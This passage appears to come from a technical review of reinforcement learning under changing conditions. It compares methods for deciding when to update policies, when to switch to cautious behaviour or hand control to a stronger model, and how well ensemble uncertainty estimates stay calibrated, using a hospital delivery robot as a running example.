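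The hopper results suggest that forecasting helps more when the world changes faster. ProST did worst of the five methods at the slowest speed and best at the three fastest. But the changing quantity followed a sine wave, which is easy to forecast, and the agent received a slightly noisy reading of it after every episode. The delivery robot would have to estimate the floor's grip itself.

### Can it help to stop updating?

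ProST keeps training until the next attempt. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent may do better to stop earlier, even if it has time to continue. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. The agent fits a trend to its past estimates of each action's value and forecasts the values for the start of the next round.
2. It updates its policy towards that forecast for G steps, using each new version as soon as it is ready.
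3. It holds the policy fixed for the remaining N steps of the round.

Pausing updates can help when the agent can predict a change but not its timing. Suppose the robot predicts that the floor will be waxed and slippery by Friday, but can't predict which day the cleaners will come. If it keeps training for the slippery floor, it may be moving needlessly slowly along a dry corridor on Tuesday. Stopping partway leaves it with a policy that is a compromise between the two floors.

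The mathematical argument splits an upper bound on dynamic regret into three parts. The part due to an unfinished policy is smallest with no hold. The limit on the part due to forecast errors doesn't depend on how the agent divides the round. The part due to change during the round is smallest when the hold takes up some but not all of the round. In a stationary environment, this last part is zero, so the bound is lowest with no hold.

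In the proof, the part due to change is the sum, over all steps, of how far the environment has moved since the current phase began. If the environment changes by one unit per step in a six-step round, continuous updating gives a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while three steps of updating followed by three of holding give (0 + 1 + 2) + (0 + 1 + 2) = 6. The second total is smaller because the count restarts when the hold begins, and it isn't obvious that a real agent's losses would restart in the same way.

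The theorem therefore shows that a non-zero hold can lower the upper bound on regret, but not that it lowers the actual regret or is best in every case. For example, a hold could reduce the bound from 100 to 80 while the actual regret rose from 40 to 50. The best hold also depends on how fast the environment changes in each phase, which an agent would have to estimate.

Lee and colleagues ran experiments in three environments. The simplest was a 12-by-3 grid where the goal moved to a different corner after 10,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which only reacts to change, never found the best route to the new goal. The forecasting version found it shortly after step 15,000. Extrapolating its changing value estimates probably helped the agent recover faster, but it hadn't foreseen the move, since recovery still took about 5,000 steps.

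The other two environments were the swimmer and the cheetah, with a target speed that rose and fell in a sine wave. The researchers compared a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with a forecasting version, and averaged the results over 36 combinations of settings. They had the forecasting agent spend between 10% and 100% of each round updating its policy. It received more reward than SAC in most cases, and updating 100% of the time was not always best.

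These results support forecasting more clearly than they support pausing. During a hold, only the policy stayed fixed. The networks that estimate action values kept learning, so the experiments don't show that an agent can stop learning altogether for part of the time. The changes in the experiments were also smooth and regular, which suited a method that extrapolates trends.

### Waiting for a detected change

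An agent could instead wait until a statistical test detects a change. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, use such a test to decide which policy to update. Their algorithm, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate table of action values for each environment. It records each state, reward and next state, and tests whether their pattern has changed. When it detects a change, it switches to the table for the next environment. If an old environment returns, the agent resumes learning from the table it saved for that environment.

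The table compares this with ordinary Q-learning, which overwrites a single set of values.

| Task | Measure | Q-learning | Context Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environment, one change | Reward | 287 | 366 |
| Random environment, three changes | Reward | 867 | 946 |
| Sensor that harvests energy | Cost | 676 | 499 |
| Traffic lights | Cost | 1,400 | 1,100 |

The gain with three changes is less certain than the others because it was smaller than the variation between runs. Both algorithms updated their values at every step, so the advantage came from keeping the environments separate, not from updating less often.

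Padakandla and colleagues assume that changes are infrequent and that the agent is given the order of the environments in advance. In one test, every alarm was correct, but the detector missed a quarter of the changes. A missed change could leave the agent one place behind in the sequence, so the next alarm would switch it to the wrong table.

The detector also misses changes that affect only actions the agent never takes, so Padakandla and colleagues make the agent act randomly sometimes. In tests where the agent already knew every environment, it acted randomly 10% of the time.

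### What forecasters show about selective updates

Recent studies of online time-series forecasters compare update rules more directly. These forecasters predict quantities such as electricity use or traffic but take no actions, so their updates don't change the data they receive. They also eventually receive the true value of everything they predicted. An agent observes only the results of the actions it took, which may make selective updating harder.

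Feedback is often late. For example, a forecast of the next 24 hours can't be fully checked until a day later. PROCEED adapts the model before that feedback arrives. It compares the current input with the latest case whose outcome is fully known, and uses the difference to adjust the model's parameters for the current forecast. Unmix Drift, a newer version, splits the inputs into components and compares those separately.

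Li, Liu and colleagues (2027) tested both methods in *Unmix Drift* with three forecasting models, five datasets and three forecast lengths. One of the two methods had the lowest mean squared error in 37 of the 45 settings, and methods that adapt without this comparison had the lowest in the other 8. With the iTransformer model, Unmix Drift's error averaged about 8% less than that of ordinary online updating.

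This is good evidence that an early signal of change can improve predictions, but the methods used it alongside regular updates, not instead of them. They also took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as ordinary online updating. With iTransformer, the gain was about 10% for 24-step forecasts and 7% for 96-step forecasts, so early adaptation wasn't more valuable when feedback took longer to arrive.

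Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, focus on avoiding unnecessary updates. Their program keeps a running total of surprise,

u = λ × (previous u) + s

where s measures how surprising the latest error is and λ is between 0 and 1. It updates only when u reaches a threshold, then lowers the total. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the threshold is 8. A single surprise of 5 fades away without causing an update, whereas a surprise of 1 at every step brings the total to 8 after 16 steps. Like the learner that looks at the order of rewards, the program relies on the fact that lasting change keeps producing errors.

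On seven artificial data streams with built-in change, Black-Mamba made 52% as many updates as a version that updated at every step, and kept 98.9% of the improvement in squared error. It updated more often where prediction was harder.

The real data were a weaker test, because on seven of the eight datasets average errors were the same to three decimal places whether the model updated always, selectively or never. The exception was exchange rates, where Black-Mamba updated at 7.5% to 10.4% of steps. On the longest forecasts, continuous updating had a squared error 1.8% higher than Black-Mamba's, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But averaged over all forecast lengths, a model that never updated did as well as Black-Mamba, so the result shows that constant updating can increase error but doesn't show that Black-Mamba chose the right moments to update.

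*AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) forecasts the workload of Alibaba's computers. It uses a simpler trigger, updating when its average recent error exceeds its average error on data held back before deployment. The table shows its results on two sets of records with no artificial changes.

| Records | Error, no updates | Error, updating at every step | Error, AdaptLSTM | Steps with an update |
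|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.1652 | 0.1588 | 0.1629 | 11.6% |
| Containers | 0.0312 | 0.0139 | 0.0312 | 0% |

On the machine records, AdaptLSTM got 35.9% of the gain from continuous updating with 11.6% of the updates. On the container records, it never updated, even though continuous updating cut the error by more than half. Miao and colleagues take the lack of updates as a sign that the detector avoids false alarms when conditions are stable. But the detector only checks whether errors have become worse than expected, so it can't detect when updating would make them much lower.

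Updating less often doesn't reduce total update time proportionally. In a timing test with an artificial sudden change, AdaptLSTM made 37 updates instead of 300, but each took over four times as long, so its total update time fell by only 45%.

It is also unclear how much the detector improves on a fixed schedule. Miao and colleagues added four kinds of artificial change to the machine records. Updating every eight steps gave slightly lower errors than AdaptLSTM for three of them, with about as many updates. In another of their tests, a similar schedule did slightly worse than AdaptLSTM for all four. The detector had a clear advantage on the container records, where the artificial changes were much more severe. After a sudden change there, the detector's error was 0.026, compared with 0.038 for updating every eight steps, and it made fewer updates.

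Gradual change is harder to detect in time. In the cases Miao and colleagues examined, AdaptLSTM typically made its first update 30 to 50 steps after a gradual change began. With a similar delay, a robot on a slowly wearing floor would make 30 to 50 more decisions based on the old grip.

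## Does acting cautiously under uncertainty make a policy more robust?

An agent that updates late can still limit the damage by acting cautiously in the meantime. If the delivery robot's readings suggest the floor has changed, it can slow down before it has worked out what changed. But a robot that is always cautious delivers late even on good floors. In several designs, the agent therefore learns a cautious way of acting in advance and uses an uncertainty estimate to decide when to switch to it.

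Even with a good estimate, this can fail if the cautious behaviour doesn't work in the new conditions.

### How GRAM moves between two modes

GRAM, Queeney and colleagues' system for walking robots, builds on a standard method called teacher-student training. A simulator has information that a real robot can't observe directly, such as the floor's friction, the load on the robot's back and the strength of each motor. An encoder network compresses this information into eight numbers, called z. The teacher version of the policy receives z along with the robot's sensor readings and learns to walk in a way that suits the conditions.

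A second network then learns to estimate z from the last 16 time steps of readings and actions, or about a third of a second. Replacing the encoder with this network produces a student policy that can run on a real robot.

The student's estimate of z is reliable only in conditions like those of training. GRAM therefore uses an epistemic neural network, which takes a random input as well as the robot's recent history. Different random inputs give different estimates of z. Training moves all the estimates towards the teacher's value in familiar conditions, so they are similar there but can differ in unfamiliar conditions. At each step, the robot draws eight estimates and calculates their mean, μ, and total variance, σ².

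The variance sets a weight, w, on the adaptive estimate:

w = exp(−b × max(σ² − d, 0))

z = wμ + (1 − w)z_rob

Here z_rob is a setting reserved for robust walking, and all eight of its numbers are zero. When w is 1, the policy adapts fully to the estimated conditions. As w approaches 0, the policy moves toward the robust setting.

The constants b and d come from variances recorded in familiar conditions at the end of training. The 90th percentile becomes d, and b is set so that w falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile. Suppose these percentiles are 1 and 3. Then b is ln(100) / (3 − 1), or about 2.3, and the gate gives these weights:

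| Variance σ² | Weight on the adaptive estimate | Weight on the robust setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With this calibration, some false alarms are expected. Even in familiar conditions, the gate moves the policy at least slightly towards the robust setting on about 10% of steps, and almost all the way on 1%.

The robust setting also needs training. The simulator runs many robots at once. At any moment, some learn to adapt using the teacher's z, while others receive z_rob and face an adversary, a second policy rewarded when the robot does badly. The adversary pushes the robot's body 5% of the time, and its pushes grow during training until they can change the robot's speed by 1 metre per second. Each robot alternates between the two kinds of training and can switch during a single walk.

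### What the gate contributes

Queeney and colleagues trained GRAM on flat, solid ground with moderate variations, such as up to 3 kg of added load. The near out-of-distribution tests used a 6 kg load, a 5° slope, 5 cm bumps, or a frozen back hip joint. The far tests used a 9 kg load, a 10° slope, 10 cm bumps, or a frozen joint chosen at random.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for how well the simulated robot followed speed commands. Contextual learning is teacher-student training with no robust mode, and robust learning is training against the adversary with no adaptation. The last three rows are altered versions of GRAM.

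| Method | In-distribution | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Contextual learning | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robust learning | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM without the uncertainty gate | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM without mixing both kinds of training in one walk | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two separate policies with an uncertainty switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Only GRAM and its version without the gate do well in all three columns, so most of the benefit comes from joint training rather than from acting on uncertainty. In the far tests, GRAM beat contextual learning by 0.16. Joint training alone accounts for 0.13 of that, and the gate adds the other 0.03, which is no more than the sum of the two reported margins of error. In the near tests, GRAM scored slightly higher without the gate.

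Mixing both kinds of training within a walk mattered much more. Without it, the far score fell to 0.46 even with the gate in place. A policy that has practised recovering from shoves seems to keep some of that skill when it walks in its adaptive mode.

The version with two separate policies had an adaptive mode, a robust mode and an uncertainty signal, but did no better than contextual learning in the far tests. The reason is unclear from the experiment. This version may have switched policies too rarely or too late, or the robust policy may have taken over in postures that never occurred in its own training.

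The gate does respond to the limits of the training data, as it should, although acting on this signal improved the scores only a little. With the original training range, a 9 kg load raised the variance and lowered the weight on the adaptive estimate, and GRAM performed about as well as robust learning. When Queeney and colleagues retrained GRAM with loads of up to 9 kg, the same load no longer raised the variance much, and GRAM performed about as well as contextual learning.

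The team also ran 105 trials on a real four-legged robot, which had to walk 6 metres. In four moderate scenarios, every method succeeded every time. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, robust learning 8.7 and contextual learning 9.4. The differences between the methods were clearer in three harder scenarios.

| Successful trials | GRAM | Robust learning | Contextual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
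| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Contextual learning often failed when the robot first stepped onto the foam or the slippery whiteboard. Robust learning failed when its wide, conservative gait got the robot stuck, so caution can cause failures.

The gap between 15 and 12 successes is weak evidence. If three failures were distributed at random among those 30 trials, all three would occur under robust learning about one time in nine. The team also didn't test the version without the gate on the real robot, so these trials can't separate the gate's effect from that of joint training.

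An agent can also use uncertainty to avoid difficult conditions. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a robot that predicts where its feet will land and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner penalizes routes over ground where that uncertainty is high, and the walking controller stays the same. The delivery robot could similarly take a longer corridor, if there is one, instead of slowly crossing a floor where its predictions are uncertain.

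### Switching when predictions start to miss

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use the size of recent prediction errors as their signal, rather than disagreement among estimates as in GRAM. Their main test was a simulated four-lane motorway with 50 other cars. They trained a safe policy, which was penalised only for collisions, and a fast policy, which was also rewarded for speed.

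A separate network forecasts how close the nearest car will be three steps later, on a scale where 0 means far away and 1 means touching. The system adds a safety margin to this forecast and switches to the safe policy if the sum reaches a threshold. It adjusts the margin with a form of adaptive conformal prediction. The margin grows whenever a forecast misses by more than the current margin and shrinks slightly otherwise, at rates meant to keep such misses near 10%.

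Suppose the forecast is 0.54, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 metres, and the threshold is 0.7. With a margin of 0.1, the total is 0.64 and the car keeps its fast policy. If recent forecast errors have raised the margin to 0.2, the total is 0.74 and the car switches to its safe policy, although the forecast is the same. The errors do no harm in themselves, but the system responds to them to prevent a collision.

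Huang and colleagues trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed higher speeds. The table gives the average speed and the average time until a collision, with runs ending after 40 seconds.

| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
| Switching policy | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |
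| Policy that receives the margin as an input | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |

Multiplying the two averages gives a rough distance for each run. In the familiar speed range, the cautious switching policy covered slightly less road than the fast policy, about 940 metres against 970. In the widest range, which included unfamiliar conditions, the switching policy covered about 880 metres and the fast policy about 480.

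But the switching car drove at about 24 or 25 metres per second in all three ranges, so it may have stayed safe mostly by driving slowly everywhere. A better test is whether it slowed down at the right moments. Huang and colleagues varied the threshold and compared their rule with five alternatives, including the same rule without a margin and one that measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. At the same level of safety, the rule with the conformal margin always let the car drive faster. The margin therefore helped the car slow down at better moments, at least in this simulator.

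In the last row of the table, the policy could learn for itself how to use the margin. It did better than the fast policy outside the familiar range but much worse than simple switching. Huang and colleagues suggest that the margin was always small during training, because all the data were familiar, so the policy never learned what to do when the margin was large. Penalising large margins in the reward didn't solve the problem. GRAM avoids this problem by training the robust setting directly and selecting it with a fixed formula.

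Switching between separate policies worked for the car but not for GRAM's walking robot. One plausible reason is that a safe driving policy can take over from a fast one in most situations, while a safe walking policy may not be able to save a robot that is already stumbling if it was never trained from that state.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on a real four-legged robot whose tracking camera could lose its position when the robot moved fast. The robot slowed down when the forecast plus the margin indicated that tracking would soon fail. It followed its path more accurately than a version without the margin, but usually took slightly longer. On most paths, the benefit was larger outside the training range. The test was small, with three runs per path.

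### Finding the right level of caution by trial

An agent can choose its level of caution without any uncertainty estimate by trying several levels and comparing the rewards. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained walking policies that give different weight to bad outcomes, measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of results. If eight trips earn 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 3 and 1, the average is 6.9, but the CVaR at α = 0.25 is 2, the average of the worst two.

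Training maximised each policy's average reward and also pushed its CVaR above a limit that rose as the policy improved. A smaller α makes the policy more cautious because CVaR then covers only rarer and worse outcomes.

No single level of caution was best in every condition. In simulation, the most cautious policies did best with noisy speed readings, delayed commands, rough ground and pushes. A moderately cautious policy did best on slippery floors and with outdated sensor readings. Ordinary PPO, which pays no special attention to bad outcomes, did best on a slope and with altered motor settings. The table shows the success rate and reward per second for three policies on a real robot. The "grass" in these tests was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

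| Policy | Flat ground | Ramp | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious (α = 0.05) | 100%, 1.05 | 55%, 0.95 | 85%, 1.01 |
| Moderately cautious (α = 0.25) | 100%, 1.31 | 70%, 1.32 | 60%, 1.14 |
| PPO | 100%, 1.35 | 30%, 1.18 | 55%, 1.09 |

Zeng and Dixit then let the robot choose among these policies with a version of the UCB bandit rule. On flat ground and on the ramp, the robot settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. Because this adaptation is reactive, the robot may fall while it is still collecting evidence. A quarter of the way through the ramp trials, it was choosing PPO 54% of the time, although PPO failed on 70% of its ramp attempts.

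On grass, the robot stopped using the very cautious policy and split its choices between the other two, even though the very cautious policy stayed upright most often. That policy earned less reward because it walked more slowly, and the reward apparently didn't penalise falls enough to offset this. Choosing caution by reward works only if the reward reflects the harm that caution is meant to prevent. The selection rule also assumes that each policy's average reward stays the same, so a robot that moves from corridor to corridor might have to relearn which policy to use each time.

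*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to a different kind of caution. It studies meta-policies, which learn to solve new tasks within a few episodes. Preparing these policies for a shift means making them search more widely for the solution, rather than move more carefully.

Suppose the delivery robot has to find out which of two rooms needs a medicine, and can visit one room per attempt. In training, room A needed it 99% of the time. If the robot visits the correct room with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average. The best strategy for the training tasks is to try A about 91% of the time and B about 9%, which takes 1.2 attempts on average. If the need later becomes equally common in both rooms, the same strategy takes 6.0. A robot that prepares for this shift by trying both rooms equally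 often needs 2 attempts on average in either case, which is 0.8 more than the first strategy if the shift doesn't happen and 4 fewer if it does.

Ajay and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem, preparing for too large or too small a shift increases regret. Their algorithm, DiAMetR, therefore trains a series of meta-policies. The first trains on the original tasks. Each later one trains against an adversary that can move the mix of tasks further from the original, towards tasks the meta-policy performs badly on. A generative model can also produce tasks outside the training range, such as targets further away than any in the data. If the meta-policies are trained for shifts of size 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, any real shift between 0.1 and 0.8 is at most a factor of two from the next level.

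DiAMetR selects a meta-policy by Thompson sampling over 250 rounds of one or more episodes each. Ajay and colleagues tested it on four simulated robot tasks, such as finding a hidden target or moving through wind. DiAMetR matched or beat three other meta-learning algorithms that also had 250 rounds of extra training on the new tasks. Its lead grew with the size of the shift. Adaptive selection also did better than always using a middle level of preparation. Always using the highest level hurt performance when the shift was small.

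Choosing a level by trial doesn't depend on an uncertainty estimate that might be wrong. However, it can reject a level only after that level performs poorly, and 250 rounds would be far too many for a robot on a slippery corner. GRAM's gate can respond within a fraction of a second.

### Large robot policies when the scene changes

Recent robot policies are often much larger networks, pretrained on many tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. A world-action model also learns to predict how the scene will develop, which might help it handle change.

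*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen such policies on simulated tasks in which something changes partway through, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. The policies ran with their released settings, so the benchmark measures how well they cope without an added cautious mode.

Each of the 8,000 cases consists of two runs with the same starting state and the same actions until the robot's gripper nears the object. One run then continues normally, while the other continues after the change. Comparing the two separates failures associated with the change from those that would have happened anyway.

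Every policy's success rate fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best performer, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but only because it rarely succeeded before the change. The change made it fail in 56.1% of the cases it would otherwise have solved, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. World-action models were not consistently better or worse than the others, so learning to predict the scene didn't by itself make a policy robust.

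Moving the target hurt 11 of the 14 policies most. A change in what the robot could see hurt others more. The performance of Fast-WAM, a world-action model, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when noise corrupted its images.

To find out whether the policies were failing because the change was sudden, Zhang and colleagues tested three of them with a new camera position from the start of the task.

| Policy | Original view | New view from the start | New view partway through |
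|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did better when the view changed partway through, probably because they had already made progress in the original view, so surprise was not the main problem. X-VLA could hardly work in the new view, so a signal that detected the change would not have helped it much unless it also had a better way to act.

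Processing new images more often didn't solve the problem either. These policies usually plan several movements at once, so they may carry out a few outdated movements before they process a new image. The experimenters varied the number of movements between images in a smaller set of 800 cases. At every setting, the success rate was 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with a change than without one. Processing images more often lowered X-VLA's success rate after a change, from 39.2% with 16 movements between images to 10.8% with two.

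One test used an idea similar to GRAM's gate. A program checked each camera image before X-VLA received it and repaired the image if it looked corrupted. This raised success under sensor noise from 40.7% to 47.7% in 300 cases. But repairing every image raised success to 47.3% and did no harm when there was no added noise. As with GRAM, most of the benefit came from the protective measure, and choosing when to apply it added little.

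### Handing over to a stronger model

A policy that has no better option in unfamiliar conditions can ask for help. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast world-action model with a slower agent based on GPT-6 Astra. The system, Judgment-in-the-Loop, adds a small component that estimates the fast model's probability of completing the task. This component learns from records of the fast model's successes and failures, using the model's internal processing of the images and the movements it is about to make.

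Before each short sequence of movements, the system compares the fast model's estimated probability with a threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the Astra agent takes over from the current position. The fast model regains control once its estimate is 5 percentage points above the threshold, a margin that prevents rapid switching between the two. Computing the estimate takes only 1.6 milliseconds.

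The table shows results on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, with Fast-WAM as the fast model.

| Who controls the robot | Success | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM alone | 39.8% | 16.8 s |
| Fast-WAM, with Astra for 30% of movement sequences | 74.5% | 31.4 s |
| Astra alone | 88.4% | 94.6 s |

Even random handovers to a stronger model would help, so the important comparison is between ways of choosing them. Handovers based on estimated success reduced failures by 57.6%, compared with 16.3% for random handovers under the same 30% limit. The best of three earlier handover systems reached 65.1% success. On a real robot arm with three tasks, the new system raised success from 44.0% to 82.0%.

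These results are much stronger evidence for acting on uncertainty than GRAM's ablation. The Astra agent is slow and expensive to call, so the timing of calls matters. GRAM without its gate already did well in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the gate had little to improve.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Li and colleagues used the agent's successful interventions, together with examples of familiar tasks, to train a repaired version of the fast model that needs no help. They derive a formula for how such training changes the chance of success:

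change = (1 − k)(c − p)

Here p is the original model's chance of success, c is that of the behaviour learned from the interventions, and k is the share of the original behaviour that the repaired model keeps. With k = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the repair raises the chance of success by 0.25 where p was 0.1, but lowers it by 0.15 where p was 0.9. The system should therefore use the repaired model only where the original is likely to fail.

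The table compares always using the repaired model with using it only when the original model's estimated chance of success is low. Tasks count as hard if the original model succeeded less than 40% of the time, and as mastered if it succeeded at least 75% of the time.

| Change in success, percentage points | Hard tasks | Mastered tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired model always on | +42.7 | −24.6 | +14.4 |
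| Repaired model only when confidence is low | +39.3 | −0.4 | +23.6 |

Selecting by uncertainty kept most of the improvement on hard tasks and avoided nearly all of the damage on mastered ones. It is therefore most valuable when the alternative behaviour helps in some situations and hurts in others. For the delivery robot, a very slow walking mode would be one such behaviour, because it prevents falls on a wet floor but wastes time on a dry one.

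The source of the uncertainty estimate also matters. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy that imitates stored demonstrations and requests expert help when a learned predictor indicates that its planned behaviour is unreliable. This worked better than requesting help when the policy's distribution over actions was spread out. That spread is a poor guide to failure because the distribution can be split between two good movements or concentrated on a bad one.

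The right kind of help depends on why the robot is uncertain. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a vision-language model checks the likely outcomes of several actions against the instruction, and conformal prediction calibrates its judgement. The system can then act, ask the user for clarification, or request retraining of the policy. If a nurse asks the delivery robot for "the blue box" and there are two, one question may resolve the uncertainty, but it won't help if the robot can't grip either box.

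All these handovers depend on predicting failures before they happen. On 5,000 test runs without help, the success probabilities estimated by Li and colleagues' system differed from actual success rates by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 16.4 or more for four other monitors. Their system still missed 13.8% of failures. The test scenes were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the estimator's training scenes. A robot in an unfamiliar hospital would need accurate estimates in surroundings where nobody had recorded its successes and failures.

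## Do learned uncertainty estimates stay accurate after a shift?

Judgment-in-the-Loop learned to estimate its chance of success from recorded successes and failures. An agent can estimate its uncertainty without such records by comparing the predictions of several trained world models, called an ensemble.

Suppose engineers train five world models on the delivery robot's braking data, each from different random starting parameters. For one braking command, the models predict stopping distances of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 cm. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 60 cm, and its disagreement u is the variance around that average:

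u = (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2

The spread is the square root of u, here about 1.4 cm. For a fast stop that the data barely cover, the models might predict 50, 65, 80, 95 and 110 cm, a spread of about 21 cm. The predictions, like GRAM's estimates, tend to differ most in unfamiliar conditions, so researchers use disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The agent needs this measure because training a policy inside a world model also finds the model's mistakes. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy searches for actions with high predicted reward, including actions whose reward the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can take the pharmacy corner at full speed, the robot will learn to do so. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from each imagined reward r:

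penalised reward = r − λu

A larger λ makes the policy more cautious.

PETS, a planning method from 2018, popularized ensembles of world models. It uses an ensemble to predict the results of many action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. In 2020, MOPO added the penalty above, and MOReL ended an imagined run with a large penalty wherever the models disagreed too much. Both learn offline from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent can't correct the model by trying new actions. Researchers still interpret the penalty differently. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), earlier work treated it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both.

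### Ranking errors and measuring their size

An uncertainty estimate should rank situations by how wrong the model is likely to be and predict the size of the error. It can rank situations perfectly and still get the sizes wrong, as in this made-up example.

| Stop | Spread | Typical error | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, dry floor | 1 cm | 5 cm | 5 |
| Fast, dry floor | 2 cm | 14 cm | 7 |
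| Slow, wet floor | 3 cm | 30 cm | 10 |
| Fast, wet floor | 4 cm | 60 cm | 15 |

The spread ranks the four stops correctly, so a robot can use it to choose the most predictable one. But a safety margin of two spreads is only 8 cm for a fast stop on a wet floor, where the robot's prediction is typically wrong by 60 cm. Multiplying every spread by 5 would correct the first row, but the spread in the last row would still be three times too small.

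Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several uncertainty penalties with the true errors of world models. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, simple ensemble variance tracked the error most closely. They also found that uncertainty was more closely related to the model's errors than to how far a situation was from the training data, so disagreement among the ensemble's models may not reliably detect a shift.

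### A walking robot trained in imagination

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used a disagreement penalty to train policies for real robots. Their world model, RWM-U, predicts the readings of a robot's own sensors, such as its speed, tilt and joint angles. For the four-legged ANYmal D, it works as follows:

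1. A shared network, the trunk, summarises the last 32 readings, which cover about two thirds of a second.
2. Five small networks, the heads, each predict a mean and a variance for the next reading.
3. The average of the five means becomes the predicted reading, and the model uses it to predict the one after that.
4. The variance between the five means measures epistemic uncertainty. The variance that the heads themselves predict is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

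The policy trains in imagined runs of 100 steps, or two seconds, with a penalty for epistemic uncertainty weighted by λ. A weight of 1 worked well. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in imagination but collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2 or above, they often stood still or barely moved.

The table gives scores on the real ANYmal D for policies that learned from different mixtures of recorded steps.

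| Training data or comparison policy | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Policy trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 |

The best mixture did clearly better than the policy that collected the data. Its lead over the simulator-trained policy was only about the size of the reported margins of error. Adding more real data lowered the score because the real recordings contained few falls and other risky events, so the world model couldn't learn to predict them.

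In simulation, policies trained with the penalty also beat policies trained the same way without it, most clearly at walking. Disagreement was evidently a useful sign of where the model was unreliable. Li and colleagues went further and called disagreement a reliable guide to the model's errors, because the two rose together in a plot of one long forecast. They didn't report how often the true readings fell within the range implied by the spread of predictions.

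### How large were the errors?

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured whether learned uncertainty estimates stay accurate after a shift. Singh rebuilt RWM-U's world model, confirmed that the rebuilt version matched the released code, and tested both models. Singh tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings of ANYmal D, cut into 20 non-overlapping stretches.

For the released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relationship. Part of this correlation arises because both tend to grow as a forecast extends further ahead. But disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps alone did at every tested forecast length of 8 steps or more.

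The predicted spreads were far too small. If errors follow a normal distribution and the spread is accurate, 68% of true values should fall within one spread of the prediction. The share that does, called one-sigma coverage, was only 16% one step ahead and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large for one step, 31 times for 100 steps and 42 times for 368 steps. A larger λ could make up for a constant shortfall, but not for one that grows with the length of the forecast.

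One cause is that the five heads share a trunk, so each member has 89% of its parameters in common with the others. If the trunk leaves out a sign that the robot is slipping, none of the heads receives it, so it can't make their predictions differ. For comparison, Singh trained ensembles of complete, separate models, and their one-sigma coverage was 6 points higher at 100 steps. Separate models also have more parameters in total, which may account for some of the gain.

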